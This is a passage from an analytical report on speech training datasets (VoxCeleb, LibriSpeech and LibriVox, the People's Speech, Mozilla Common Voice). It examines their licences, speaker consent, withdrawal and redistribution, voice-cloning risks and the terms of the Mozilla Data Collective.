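*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of professional voice actors, cites VoxCeleb as a precedent, showing that speaker recognition research commonly uses public recordings without individual consent. The researchers were more careful than VoxCeleb's makers. They anonymised the actors, withheld the voiceprints and offered a way to be removed. But they also cloned some of the actors' voices without permission to measure the harm that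 unauthorised cloning could do. They acknowledged the tension and did not claim that an actor's silence amounted to consent.

### Whose licence is it?

The licence text, Oxford VGG's *VoxCeleb Dataset*, puts "the data" under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they give credit. It also states that the original owners keep the copyright in both the original videos and the cropped versions.

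These statements are compatible only if the licence covers only what the makers created, such as the timings, the face positions and perhaps the selection of clips. But the package described in the licence includes the cropped audio and video, so a developer could easily assume that the Creative Commons terms cover those too. The text also disclaims all warranties, so the developer bears the risk of being wrong.

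The dataset's current page adds to the confusion by offering VoxCeleb "for research purposes" under the same licence, which has no such restriction. A company would conclude that commercial use is fine if it read only the licence's name, but might not if it read the whole sentence.

Praat, a program for analysing speech, includes a speaker recognition model trained on VoxCeleb2. Praat's *VoxCeleb CC-BY-4.0 license* reproduces Oxford's terms because the model's developers treat it as inheriting the licence of its training data. Users can therefore trace the model back to VoxCeleb, which many products do not allow.

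VoxTube uses openly licensed videos, which reduces the copyright problem. However, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) point out in *VoxTubeS* that open licensing does not address the exposure of people's biometric data.

### What happened after Oxford withdrew the audio

Oxford replaced its public download link with the privacy notice. *SynVox2* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that VoxCeleb2 was no longer on the official website by September 2023, and that VGGFace2, the source of its names, had also been withdrawn. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found a statement on the Oxford site that the audio for both VoxCeleb corpora was no longer available there.

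Joon Son Chung, one of VoxCeleb's makers, moved to KAIST, a South Korean university. KAIST's VoxCeleb page offers the YouTube addresses and timings to anyone and takes requests for the audio and video. Huh and colleagues had promised in 2024 that the competition's training data would remain free and available to researchers. Oxford's withdrawal therefore seems to have changed the distributor rather than ended distribution, though the request process at least lets the distributor see who is asking.

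People can also download VoxCeleb without requesting access by using a torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers. The *voxceleb* torrent on Academic Torrents offers about 270 gigabytes of audio. Its uploader argues that many published results depend on VoxCeleb and that other researchers must be able to reproduce them. That is a reasonable scientific concern, but the torrent leaves Oxford with no practical way to recall the recordings, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on.

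Other copies have appeared with their own conditions:

- A copy on Hugging Face included video as well as audio. It carried a Creative Commons ShareAlike licence, which requires people to release adaptations on the same terms. Oxford chose the Attribution licence instead, but its own text also requires anyone who modifies or redistributes the dataset to follow the same conditions.
- Compute Canada's *VoxCeleb* describes a copy on a Canadian research computer, open to users who declared that they had registered with Oxford.
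- OpenSLR's *VoxCeleb Data* provides lists of the speakers' identities, genders and nationalities, which Oxford's site no longer distributes.

The address lists at KAIST have an advantage over these copies. If someone deletes a video from YouTube, later users can't download its audio. But the uploader controls that, and a celebrity who objects would have to persuade each broadcaster or fan account to act. (Removing one contributor's clips from a corpus that people joined voluntarily is a different problem, which arises with Mozilla Common Voice.)

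Withdrawing the dataset also does not affect models already trained on it. The speaker recognition model in Praat works without the original clips. Zhang and colleagues used another model trained on VoxCeleb to test whether their own anonymised recordings could be traced to the speakers.

### Replacing the voices

Withdrawing VoxCeleb without a substitute would make years of research hard to check or extend. Miao and colleagues tried to create a substitute by giving each speaker in VoxCeleb2 an artificial voice. When speaker recognition software compared real clips with the disguised ones, its equal error rate rose from about 2% to between 28% and 35% (random guessing would give 50%).

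Replacing the real voices with artificial ones made the corpus much less useful. A model trained on the real voices had an error rate of 1.33% on VoxCeleb1, compared with 7.38% for the best model trained on the artificial voices. The artificial speakers sounded too similar to one another, which probably made it harder for the model to learn what distinguishes people.

In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested seven artificial versions of VoxTube, based on 1.29 million English clips from 1,511 speakers. They also tested an attacker who combined 30 clips from each person. With the real recordings, this attacker picked the right person out of 1,000 every time. With one of the better artificial versions, the attacker was right in 2.5% of attempts, which is still 25 times the rate expected from guessing. Models trained on this version had an error rate of 12.4%, against 4.75% for models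 trained on the real voices. The most private version reduced the attacker's success rate to about 1%, but models trained on it performed close to chance.

Miao and colleagues assume that a trusted organisation would hold the real recordings and never release them, but VoxCeleb's recordings already circulate as a torrent. The artificial substitutes keep the speakers' words, so someone with the torrent could probably match the transcripts and recover the names without recognising the voices.

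### Spotify's podcast dataset

Spotify had more control over the withdrawal of its podcast dataset. In 2020 it released about 100,000 English podcast episodes for non-commercial research, and it later added a Portuguese collection that brought the total to more than 100,000 hours. Researchers had to apply for access, so Spotify knew who had received the audio. It closed the dataset to new users in 2023 and attributed the decision to shifting priorities, not to copyright or complaints from speakers.

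Closing access did not delete the copies that researchers already had. Spotify had a list of recipients, so it was better placed than Oxford to ask for the copies back, but it doesn't appear to have published an account of what happened to them. Models trained on the episodes, including systems that summarise podcasts, could stay in use. A podcast guest who learned of the dataset after it closed would have had no easy way to find out which models had been trained on her voice.

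## LibriSpeech and the People's Speech: reuse under open licences

The people in LibriSpeech chose to share their recordings, unlike the celebrities in VoxCeleb, who were not asked. They were volunteers for LibriVox, which has published free audiobooks since 2005. Its readers choose books that are in the public domain in the United States, meaning that copyright does not restrict their use, and they put their recordings in the public domain too. The People's Speech, a later and larger corpus, consists of recordings from the Internet Archive that uploaders marked as public domain or openly licensed. Many of the people heard in it did not release the recordings themselves, because someone else uploaded them.

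### Turning audiobooks into training data

An audiobook usually has one speaker and little background noise, and its text already exists, so a dataset maker can get transcripts without paying anyone to type them. In *MLS*, Pratap, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe how they did this for Multilingual LibriSpeech. Software cut the audio into clips of 10 to 20 seconds, at pauses where possible. A speech recognition model made a rough transcript of each clip, and a search program found the best-matching passage in the book. The researchers used that passage as the transcript unless it differed from the rough version by more than 40%, in which case they dropped the clip.

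*LibriSpeech* (2015) matched audio clips to the text of books. *Libri-Light* (Kahn, Rivière and colleagues, 2019) left out the transcripts and collected far more audio, for research on models that learn mostly from unlabelled speech. *Libriheavy* (2023) then added transcripts to Libri-Light, itself a derived dataset.

| Corpus | Year | Hours | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2015 | 982 | 2,484 |
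| Libri-Light | 2019 | 62,200 | 7,439 |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 2020 | About 50,000 | About 5,600 in English |
| Libriheavy (largest training set) | 2023 | 50,794 | 6,736 |

The totals overlap heavily because all four corpora draw on the same audiobooks. An audiobook reader who wanted her voice removed would have to ask each dataset maker. She would also have to find the copies of LibriVox itself, such as *LibriVox Mirror* on Hugging Face, which held 88,416 hours of audio at the end of August 2026.

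Pratap and colleagues also added gender labels that the readers had not supplied. They wanted equal numbers of men and women in their test sets, so they used software to guess each speaker's gender from the voice. It was right for 95% of 146 LibriSpeech speakers. At that accuracy, about 280 of the English speakers in the new corpus would be mislabelled. To cut up the audiobooks for this open corpus, the researchers, who worked at Facebook, used models trained on a private collection of audio from videos that users had shared publicly. They describe that data as fully de-identified.

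LibriSpeech became the usual test for English speech recognition but is now too easy. Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Loquacious Set* that models make almost no errors on its clean, read speech. Their 25,000-hour collection includes material from Libriheavy and the People's Speech, so some LibriVox readers' recordings are now in a dataset three steps removed from the one they may know.

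### From recognition to synthesis

LibriSpeech's makers designed it for speech recognition, but other researchers soon used it to generate speech. *LibriTTS* (2019) attributes this reuse partly to the licence, which allows commercial use, and offers a version of the corpus adapted for synthesis. The licence does not distinguish between the two purposes, though only synthesis can reproduce a reader's voice.

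The clearest case is LJ Speech, a standard speech synthesis corpus made from recordings of a single LibriVox volunteer, Linda Johnson. According to *The LJ Speech Dataset*, it has 13,100 clips, almost 24 hours of speech, from seven non-fiction books. A model trained only on these clips learns to speak like her. The page places no restrictions on use but includes a request to use the dataset "for good and not evil". The suggested citation lists Johnson as co-author with Keith Ito, who prepared the clips, so she gets more credit than most people whose voices are in training data. On Hugging Face, users must also agree not to try to identify the speaker, although the same page, *LJ Speech* by Ito and Johnson, names her.

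At NVIDIA, Bakhturina, Lavrukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Hi-Fi Multi-Speaker English TTS Dataset*, treated synthesis as needing separate permission. They began with 250 readers who had each recorded at least 50 hours, chose ten mainly for sound quality, and published 292 hours of their speech with their names or usernames. When the researchers selected a voice for a synthesis application, they sought the reader's written consent, and they urged other developers to do the same. They describe no similar request before publishing the dataset, so anyone who downloads it can ignore the advice. (NVIDIA has since become a defendant in one of the Illinois voiceprint lawsuits, which journalists and podcasters filed in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).)

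### What LibriVox tells its readers

LibriVox is unusually frank about what volunteers give up. Its *Copyright and Public Domain* says that anyone can use the recordings "however they wish", including for profit and without credit, and tells volunteers that they "really have to let go". People have already remixed readings into music and sold CDs on eBay. LibriVox also warns of less welcome uses, such as a reading of Darwin as the background to a pornographic film.

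Neither list mentions AI. All the examples involve someone playing, selling or altering a recording that the volunteer made, whereas a synthetic voice can read words that the volunteer never saw. A volunteer could accept every listed use and still be surprised by a clone of their voice. However, LibriVox says plainly that the examples are not limits, and the permission could hardly be broader.

Some LibriVox readers knew about AI uses early on and welcomed them. On the forum of VoxForge, an open speech recognition project, a reply to dims (2009) in the thread *relatiob with librivox* mentions LibriVox readers who had given the project uncompressed recordings. On LibriVox's own forum, one participant in the thread *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings* said that the thought of someone "turning an honest penny" from a reading would keep him warm all day. Another wondered whether some volunteers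 understood what the public domain meant, and a third said that knowing the definition was different from facing the practical consequences.

A 2024 forum thread, *Plato's Socrates, Librivox readers and AI*, discussed a developer who had cloned five LibriVox readers' voices for a free game based on Plato's works. His tool needed only about three ten-second samples of each voice. After generating the speech, he told the readers and asked for their blessing. One of the five was delighted and didn't want a credit. Another forum member asked whether releasing a recording really meant surrendering all rights in one's voice. A third worried that professional narrators could lose work if their clones read badly, or read something they found objectionable. A LibriVox administrator replied that the project was legal under US law. That is accurate as to copyright, but some American states also give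 people rights over the use of their voice. The developer eventually credited only LibriVox, where he said he had gone first because of its permissive licence.

Some readers' objections have little to do with AI. In *Donation taken from Librivox and sold on Apple Books!*, a volunteer who found donated recordings on sale complained about the profit and, above all, about the invented name given to the narrator. LibriVox would like people to give credit but cannot require it. Each LibriVox file begins with the reader's name and the book's title, but these words are not in the book's text, so they tend to be lost when software matches the audio to the text. Bakhturina and colleagues found that removing the first three seconds of a file improved the matching.

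Professional voice actors have objected on the volunteers' behalf. *VoiceProductions and BELVA Push for Regulation to Protect Voice Rights* (2025), a press release carried by The Auto Channel, estimates that AI companies are using 30,000 to 40,000 hours of LibriVox recordings. A voice-over company issued it with a Belgian actors' union, whose members compete with synthetic voices. The release correctly notes that the volunteers' permission did not mention AI, but it wrongly describes that permission as intended for educational and non-profit use, since LibriVox allows commercial use and tells volunteers so.

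LibriVox decided early on against a Creative Commons licence because it did not want to add restrictions to public-domain books. Its volunteers also have no money to enforce one. Readers who want to set conditions on reuse can instead upload their own recordings to the Internet Archive under such a licence, where the recordings would be among those that the People's Speech draws on.

### The People's Speech

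MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, made the People's Speech because audiobooks are a poor substitute for everyday speech. Galvez, Diamos and colleagues (2021) wanted a corpus that included conversation and background noise and that companies could legally use.

Galvez and colleagues describe a failed attempt by Baidu, the Chinese technology company, to publish a speech dataset in 2018. Baidu had paid crowdworkers to record 12,000 hours of English. Its lawyers concluded that the agreement with the 9,600 speakers covered use by Baidu but not public release or unrestricted commercial reuse. Baidu could not feasibly contact thousands of people for new permission, so it kept the data private. Galvez and colleagues could publish their own corpus because they used recordings that already had a public licence, relying on permission from uploaders rather than an agreement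 with the speakers.

The researchers searched the Internet Archive for audio with transcripts and found 52,500 suitable hours:

| Status given on the Internet Archive | Hours |
|---|---|
| US government work | 28,034 |
| Other public domain | 11,713 |
| CC BY-SA (credit, and adaptations under the same terms) | 8,273 |
| CC BY (credit only) | 4,496 |

The People's Speech excludes recordings under licences that ban commercial use. It also excludes those under licences that ban adaptations, because its creators thought that cutting up a recording and matching it to a transcript probably created one. They rejected YouTube, even its openly licensed videos, after lawyers advised that the site's terms might not allow downloading. They were more cautious about this than the makers of VoxCeleb, which was collected from YouTube.

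The government recordings are in the public domain because US law gives federal works no copyright, regardless of whether the people recorded consented. The wider collection includes interviews, sermons, court recordings and material about health. Galvez and colleagues acknowledge that the sources rarely identify the speakers.

The second corpus, Unsupervised People's Speech, does not require transcripts and is therefore much larger. MLCommons' *Introducing the Unsupervised People's Speech dataset* (2025) describes more than a million hours of audio from the Internet Archive, with the same range of licences. The upload history of *unsupervised_peoples_speech* (2023) shows that the files had been on Hugging Face since November 2023. The recordings are uncut, so they include any spoken introductions and credits unless a developer removes them.

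### What MLCommons checked

| Question | The People's Speech | Unsupervised People's Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which licence did the uploader select? | Recorded | Recorded in a licence file |
| Does the recording contain speech? | Compared with its transcript | Software detected 821,412 hours |
| What language is it in? | Estimated from the transcript | Whisper detected 89 languages |
| Is it a duplicate? | About 600 hours found by comparing transcripts | Check unfinished at release |
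| Could the uploader grant the licence? | No check described | No check described |
| Did the speakers agree? | No check described | No check described |

The technical checks were useful but imperfect. For the first corpus, a professional transcriber typed out 100 random clips. Of the existing transcripts for these clips, 34 had no errors, but 44 had error rates of 8% to 35%. The makers later sorted clips into "clean" and "noisy" sets and discarded the worst. According to The Gradient's *New Datasets to Democratize Speech Recognition Technology*, they also found an audiobook read by a synthetic voice, and Mandarin speech with an English "transcript" produced by a speech recogniser.

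For the second corpus, Whisper's third most common result was that a recording contained no speech. Another model had already selected the recordings for containing speech, so at least one of the two models misclassified each of these. The count of 89 languages also shows little about how the data is divided among them. *Unsupervised People's Speech (The Million Hour Audio Dataset)*, the dataset card by Galvez, Hileman and colleagues (2023), describes almost all the data as American-accented English.

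Mislabelled uploads are a more serious problem, because both corpora rely on the licence the uploader selected. Someone can post another person's podcast under CC BY, and software will treat the label as permission. This is sometimes called licence laundering. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a text dataset that includes transcribed videos, describes it as "rampant" on YouTube. To avoid it, the dataset's makers hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently published original, openly licensed material, and still collected over 470,000 hours. The problem may be smaller on the Internet Archive, but MLCommons doesn't report checking even a sample of its labels. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) found that audio datasets often contain significant amounts of copyrighted work.

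Galvez and colleagues anticipated some errors, such as a copyrighted song playing in the background, and planned a way for third parties to have material removed. Until someone complains, the dataset's users bear the risk of these errors.

### An invented example: a lecture and a question

Suppose a local history society hosts a public lecture about a closed hospital. The society records it and uploads the hour-long video, with subtitles, to the Internet Archive under CC BY 4.0. During the questions, a woman in the audience says that she was a patient there in 1987 and names her illness.

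| Person | Copyright | Use of the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Probably owns the recording and can license it | Has no voice in the recording |
| Lecturer | Probably owns the text of the lecture, so the society needs permission to license it | Agreed to speak and perhaps to appear online; training depends on what the society explained |
| Questioner | Has licensed nothing, and may own no copyright in a short question | May have seen a notice about filming, but nobody asked about training |

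A dataset maker sees only "CC BY 4.0" and the name of the society. If the society never asked the lecturer about the licence, the label is wrong for the text of the lecture. The lecturer's permission would resolve the copyright problem but would not change the questioner's position.

Under CC BY, anyone who shares the recording must link to the licence, say whether they changed anything and, if the uploader supplied a name, credit the creator. They may do this in any reasonable way. Cutting the lecture into 15-second clips produces 240 files, and the question might fill two of them. The People's Speech lists the author of each licensed work in a spreadsheet, which MLCommons offers as a separate download on its *People's Speech* page. One line crediting the society would probably be enough for all 240 clips. The lecturer's name would appear only if the society had put it in the author field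 or the title.

The separate spreadsheet is easy to lose, and a researcher who copies 20 clips into a new corpus without it breaks the terms of the licence. As the copyright owner, the society could object, but it would first have to recognise a few seconds of its lecture in someone else's dataset.

Better attribution might not help the questioner, because adding her name to the clip would connect her to her illness. If she knows that the People's Speech exists, she can search the spreadsheet for the society's name, which a guest in the Emilia corpus cannot do.

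### What the licence leaves out

In its plain-language summary of CC BY 4.0, Creative Commons warns that the licence "may not give you all of the permissions necessary for your intended use", for example because of publicity, privacy or moral rights. Publicity rights let people control commercial uses of their identity, which in some places includes their voice. Creative Commons also advises people to obtain all the necessary rights before they apply a licence.

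The licence excludes privacy and publicity rights, with one exception. The person granting the licence agrees, as far as the law allows, not to use their own privacy or publicity rights to block what the licence permits. A lecturer who uploads her own talk therefore gives up more than a lecturer whose host uploads it, though neither can give up the rights of an audience member who asks a question. The exception goes only as far as the licensed uses require, so it is uncertain whether it would cover a synthetic copy of the lecturer's voice reading something new.

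The licence may also matter less for copyright than it seems to, because its conditions apply only where someone needs the owner's permission. If a court decides that copyright law already allows a particular kind of training, the developer can do that training without following the licence's terms on credit or sharing. The People's Speech keeps about 3,100 hours of CC BY-SA material separate because some users had legal concerns about training on it. The second corpus is licensed as a whole under CC BY-SA, so users who want the more permissive terms of a particular recording have to look in the licence file.

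The case for open speech data is nonetheless strong. The best speech recognition models have often relied on recordings that outsiders could not obtain. A purchased corpus was usually licensed to one organisation, which was impractical for a consortium with more than 50 members, and company lawyers often treated even benchmarking as commercial use. Open data lets small companies and universities compete, and lets others find mistakes. MLCommons published the code that built the People's Speech, but the code for Multilingual LibriSpeech was private, which made it harder for outsiders to contribute corrections. Reusing existing transcripts was also much cheaper than labelling by hand, which Galvez and colleagues had estimated would cost $5 million for 100,000 hours, or $50 an hour. Matching 52,500 hours to transcripts cost about $3,000, or 6 cents an hour.

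Open licences are meant to allow unforeseen uses, and Keith Achorn, one of the makers of the People's Speech, presents this as a strength in VentureBeat's *MLCommons releases open source datasets for speech recognition*. Consent to a stated use cannot cover unforeseen ones. Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* argues that licences and governance should instead follow the wishes of the people who contribute speech. Following those wishes is easier when contributors come to a project directly than when a consortium collects a million hours from an archive.

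For speech recognition, an accurate open licence seems a reasonable basis for using a public lecture, though less so for a questioner's medical history. Voice synthesis needs a stronger basis. Galvez and colleagues suggest that their cleaner recordings could be useful for synthesis, but they also worry that the dataset could enable voice cloning. NVIDIA's practice of asking before using a person's voice would deal with the most obvious harm, and it is practical when a product has only a few voices. It doesn't help with a model that learns from thousands of speakers and can imitate anyone from a short sample.

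MLCommons planned to let "creators of content" withdraw their work even though the licences permit its use. In the example, the society could ask MLCommons to remove the video. The questioner did not create it, so MLCommons would have to interpret its policy generously to accept a request from her. Removal would also affect only future downloads, and one copy of the People's Speech dataset card showed 15,254 downloads in one month.

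## Mozilla Common Voice: sentences donated by volunteers

Common Voice is a speech corpus that volunteers record on a website, usually one sentence at a time. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes Firefox, started it in 2017. Volunteers deal directly with the dataset maker, whereas the People's Speech relies on whoever uploaded a recording. They also know when they record that developers will train models on their voices, which few LibriVox readers could have foreseen in 2005.

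### From a sentence to a dataset

Volunteers collect sentences for other people to read aloud. Common Voice requires each sentence to be in the public domain and shorter than 15 words, and two people must approve it. Contributors then choose a language and read a sentence into a microphone, which they can do without an account. The site asks contributors to speak in their normal accent. The Mozilla Foundation has raised the maximum length of a clip from 10 seconds to 15.

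According to the site, developers of voice applications can use the dataset to train machine learning models. A separate privacy notice covers the public release of the recordings and any demographic details under CC0, according to a summary on the contracts site git.law (2025). CC0 is a Creative Commons document that people use to give up their copyright in a work, so anyone can use it for any purpose without giving credit.

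Contributors who open an account can choose to add their age, sex and accent. Mozilla publishes these details with the clips but withholds usernames and email addresses. Withholding these protects contributors from strangers but also makes it hard for contributors to find their own recordings. In the Mozilla forum thread *How can i have my own voices?*, Ardin asked for a copy of their clips. One reply explained that the published dataset could not supply them, and another suggested that people in Europe could make a request under data protection law.

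Other volunteers listen to clips and compare them with the written sentences. They should reject a clip if they can't understand it or if other people are talking, but not because the accent differs from their own. Common Voice publishes every clip, including those nobody has checked, and puts clips that two people reject in a separate subset. It removes a clip only when the contributor asks.

Common Voice's *Release live* (2025) reports that the read-speech collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages in December 2025, of which volunteers had validated 25,886 hours. The June 2026 announcement, also titled *Release live*, adds 598 hours and four new datasets, including Khmer and Abaza, a language of the Caucasus, so the total is probably above 39,500 hours. Mozilla's figures for the number of contributors are less consistent. Mozilla Foundation's press release *Mozilla Data Collective redefines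 how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) gives both "over 1 million" and 750,000. An exact count is difficult because people can contribute without an account.

### Answers in the speaker's own words

In the original collection, the words in a clip reveal almost nothing about the person reading them. Since 2025 Mozilla has also published Spontaneous Speech, in which volunteers answer questions and other volunteers approve the transcripts. These recordings are closer to ordinary talk, but the answers can contain facts about the speaker's life.

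Common Voice (2025) describes an early English version with nine hours of speech from 148 people, an average of about 3 minutes 40 seconds each. The dataset includes the question, the transcript, the speaker's age and gender if they gave them, and a code that links all of one user's clips. If someone mentions their home town in one answer and their job in another, neither answer may identify them on its own, but the code lets a reader connect the two.

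The risk of being identified is greater for speakers of small languages. The June 2026 release added only 28.7 hours of spontaneous speech across all languages, and one of the new languages was Shimaore, spoken on the island of Mayotte. If only a few dozen people have contributed in such a language, a neighbour might recognise one of them from their voice and approximate age.

Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* (2025) nevertheless describes the released clips as "not reasonably linkable by a listener to any individual or device". This may be true if the listener is a stranger who hears one read sentence, but it is doubtful if the listener is a relative or if software compares voiceprints. The claim is harder to defend when speakers talk about themselves.

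### What the volunteers agree to

Common Voice contributors agree to much more specific uses of their recordings than LibriVox readers do. They agree to record for AI, to let volunteers hear their clips, and to let Mozilla publish the clips for anyone to download.

Volunteers should expect commercial use, since in 2019 Mozilla promised in *Sharing our Common Voices* to make the data available to startups as well as researchers. But volunteers can't know which companies will use a clip or what for. Many probably hoped for projects like one mentioned in Mozilla's press release, a chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights. Another company could use the same clips to improve a call-centre robot or a surveillance product. The labels for age and gender would also let researchers train software to guess those traits from other people's voices, as they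 did with Mixer.

Speech synthesis is harder to reconcile with what Mozilla tells people. The dataset's description lists its intended uses as training and testing speech recognition, language learning and language revitalisation. Synthesis isn't listed, but CC0 allows it, and a single clip can be long enough to clone a voice. Someone who contributed in 2017 could reasonably have thought they were helping computers understand speech, without knowing that their recordings might one day be used to imitate their voice.

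CC0 is also poorly suited to voice recordings because it mainly deals with copyright. Contributors read public-domain sentences that someone else usually wrote, so they may have little copyright in the clip to give up. The sound of the voice is the valuable and personal part. The CC0 text also covers publicity and privacy rights in a person's image or likeness, so contributors may lose some ability to object to a clone of their voice. Countries differ on whether "likeness" includes a voice and whether a court would uphold such a waiver. European data protection rights are separate, and people generally can't sign them away in a copyright document.

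Kyutai, the French laboratory that trained voice models on Meta's recorded conversations, is blunter with people who donate their voices to its Unmute project. In its policy, Kyutai warns them not to consent to public release, or to the training of its speech synthesis models, if they don't want others to reproduce their voices for purposes they may find harmful. It also admits that it has limited means of enforcing its rules once the dataset is open.

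Mozilla could easily show a similar warning when people record. It might put some people off, but they are the ones whose consent to voice cloning is most doubtful now. For speech recognition, the existing consent seems about as good as an open project can get.

### Asking for a recording back

Contributors can ask Mozilla to delete their recordings by filling in a contact form. If they delete their profile first, the link between the account and the clips is broken, so Mozilla can't find the recordings and they stay in the database. People who contributed without an account presumably have the same difficulty, though Mozilla also holds the least information about them.

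Mozilla also warns that "data integrity issues" may prevent it from honouring every request, but doesn't explain what these are. One possibility is that removing clips would change the fixed test sets researchers use to compare models, making new results harder to compare with old ones.

If Mozilla grants a contributor's request to remove clips, it can leave them out of future releases. Developers who already have the files may not hear about the removal, and CC0 permanently allows them to use the clips under copyright law. Some developers do act on withdrawals. In *MCV_train_list_update* on Hugging Face, m-wosik deleted entries from a derived dataset because contributors had asked Common Voice to remove the clips, but this depended on a person noticing the change and editing a file by hand.

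Deleting the files would not change models already trained on them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time in response to all the clips, so a finished model has no separate part that corresponds to one volunteer. A developer could retrain the model without that volunteer's clips, but has little reason to spend the money for one person. The Open Source Initiative lists the lack of any "realistic way for individuals to remove their data from models" among the gaps in AI governance.

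Mozilla has tried to limit the spread of copies. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which runs a registry of open technology, Common Voice keeps a list of downloaders for the purposes of the right to be forgotten and tries to reduce mirroring. With such a list, Mozilla can tell known recipients about a deletion. It can't do that for people who got the dataset from someone else, which is the best argument for its ban on re-hosting. (Oxford's withdrawal of VoxCeleb ran into the same problem with a whole corpus.)

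### The move to the Mozilla Data Collective

For years, developers could download Common Voice from its own website after giving an email address. Mozilla now distributes it through the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where organisations share datasets under terms they choose.

In 2025 Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* told contributors that language communities had been asking for licences other than CC0 and for somewhere to publish recordings they had collected elsewhere. Generative AI also raised a political concern. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that communities that had contributed enthusiastically began to ask who benefits when a few large AI companies absorb open data.

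Common Voice's *September dataset release* (2025) announced that version 23 and all later versions would be on the new platform from 17 September 2025. In October, the Mozilla Foundation made the platform the only official source of Common Voice, although the original announcement had promised that older versions would stay on the Common Voice site. By the official launch on 6 November, every downloader had to open an account and accept new terms. Mozilla's copy of version 13 on Hugging Face is now empty, but its page still recorded 2,066 downloads in one month, probably by scripts that nobody had updated.

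In May 2026 the platform became a separate British social enterprise, with up to $10 million from its parent, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). At the time, it had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations.

Mozilla Data Collective's contracts give most of the control over a dataset to the organisation that uploads it, although the platform promises control in its publicity to the people who create the data. Speakers are not parties to these contracts. Under the *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the uploading organisation owns the dataset or has the owner's permission, chooses the licence and guarantees that it has obtained every legally required consent. It is also responsible for pursuing anyone who breaks the licence. The platform hosts the files, exclusively by default, but has no duty to enforce anything. Common Voice's listings name the project itself as "steward",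 meaning the body that looks after the data on the contributors' behalf.

The provider terms also require written approval to upload anything that "could reasonably be used to create biometric identifiers". This is an odd rule for a platform that grew out of a speech project, because almost any clear recording of speech fits that description. Read literally, the rule would require approval for nearly every speech corpus, including Common Voice.

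Common Voice itself remains free and under CC0. Other providers listed by the Mozilla Data Collective use a range of licences:

- Creative Commons licences that require credit, and in some cases ban commercial use or require adaptations to carry the same terms.
- The GPL, a software licence, which covers three collections of bilingual speech, two of them in Welsh and another language.
- NOODL, a licence from Africa. (Licences that language communities write for themselves come up again with Te Hiku Media.)
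- Custom terms, which may limit use to a region, an industry or a type of user.

The licence labels aren't always reliable. One Japanese speech corpus lists its licence as "libribox", apparently a misspelling of LibriVox, which is not a licence.

Providers can also charge for their datasets. They set the price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays the platform an extra 5% of the price. The paid service opened on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*. Sellers need not be language communities; Pangeanic, a company that supplies AI training data, has joined as a provider. Whether speakers receive any of the money depends on their arrangement with the provider.

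### Public-domain recordings with access conditions

The English listing for Common Voice gives the licence as CC0, which lets anyone copy the recordings. It also prohibits users from re-hosting or re-sharing them, which appears to conflict with the licence, and from trying to identify the speakers.

The CC0 dedication and the access conditions can coexist. CC0 removes a copyright owner's power to object to copying by anyone in the world, while the access conditions are promises that a user makes in exchange for the download. A person can give up copyright in a recording and still refuse to give the file to anyone who won't accept certain rules, much as a museum can forbid visitors to photograph a painting whose copyright has expired.

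It is unclear whether the re-hosting ban applies to datasets under CC0. One clause of Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbids hosting a dataset elsewhere "except as expressly permitted" by its licence. CC0 permits all copying, so a developer could argue that the exception cancels the ban. Mozilla could reply that an appendix, which applies in addition to any licence, forbids redistribution without that exception. This second reading is probably closer to what Mozilla intended. The ban on identifying speakers has no exception for what a licence permits.

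| Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| CC0 dedication | Those who gave up their rights, who can't reclaim them |
| Ban on identifying speakers | Account holders who accepted the platform's terms |
| Ban on re-hosting | The same account holders, unless the exception for CC0 applies |
| List of intended uses | Probably nobody, since CC0 sets no limits on purpose |
| Data protection law | Organisations within its reach that process the recordings, however they got them |

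Suppose a student downloads the corpus and passes a copy to a company. The student has broken an agreement with the platform, but the company is not a party to it. Because the corpus is released under CC0, the company can train on the copy without infringing copyright. The contractual ban on identifying speakers would not apply to the company, though data protection law might.

The listings have become less clear about who their conditions bind. In the early Spontaneous Speech listing, the conditions began with "You agree". By March 2026, Common Voice (2026) had replaced this with "It is forbidden", which is less accurate because it suggests that the rule binds everyone who comes across the files.

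Mozilla can close the account of a user who breaks the rules and tell them to delete their copies. But the duty to delete is subject to the dataset's licence, so under CC0 the user could again claim a right to keep the files. A speaker who is harmed can report the user to Mozilla but would probably struggle to enforce a contract between Mozilla and the user.

Mozilla's launch press release lists watermarks and tags specific to each user, which could in principle reveal whose copy leaked. But on the same day, Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported that the platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, acknowledged that ways of enforcing custom licence terms did not yet exist. In a later interview, Entrepreneur UK's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, Lewis-Jong described using automated checks, contracts, takedowns and user reports, but conceded that these would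 not eliminate the risk of "bad actors".

### Who benefits from openness

The case for CC0 is strongest for languages the market does not serve. Companies own most voice datasets and have little reason to collect Laz or Kabardian, two of the fastest-growing languages in the June 2026 release. With CC0 recordings, a small developer can build a speech recogniser for such a language without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer, and can add other data without checking whether two licences conflict. Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025) presents donated speech as an alternative to both scraping and low-wage data work.

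CC0 gives the largest companies the same permission. Volunteers do the recording and checking for free, and charities and donors pay for the website, while a company can use the resulting data in a product it sells back to the same community. Emmanuel Ngué Um, a Basaa speaker at the University of Yaoundé I in Cameroon, welcomes the benefits of AI for African languages but wants "fair collaboration" between those who supply data and those who build services. Axios found that communities don't all want payment. Some would limit use to their own region or to research, and others accept commercial use by anyone except a technology giant, but CC0 doesn't allow any of these conditions.

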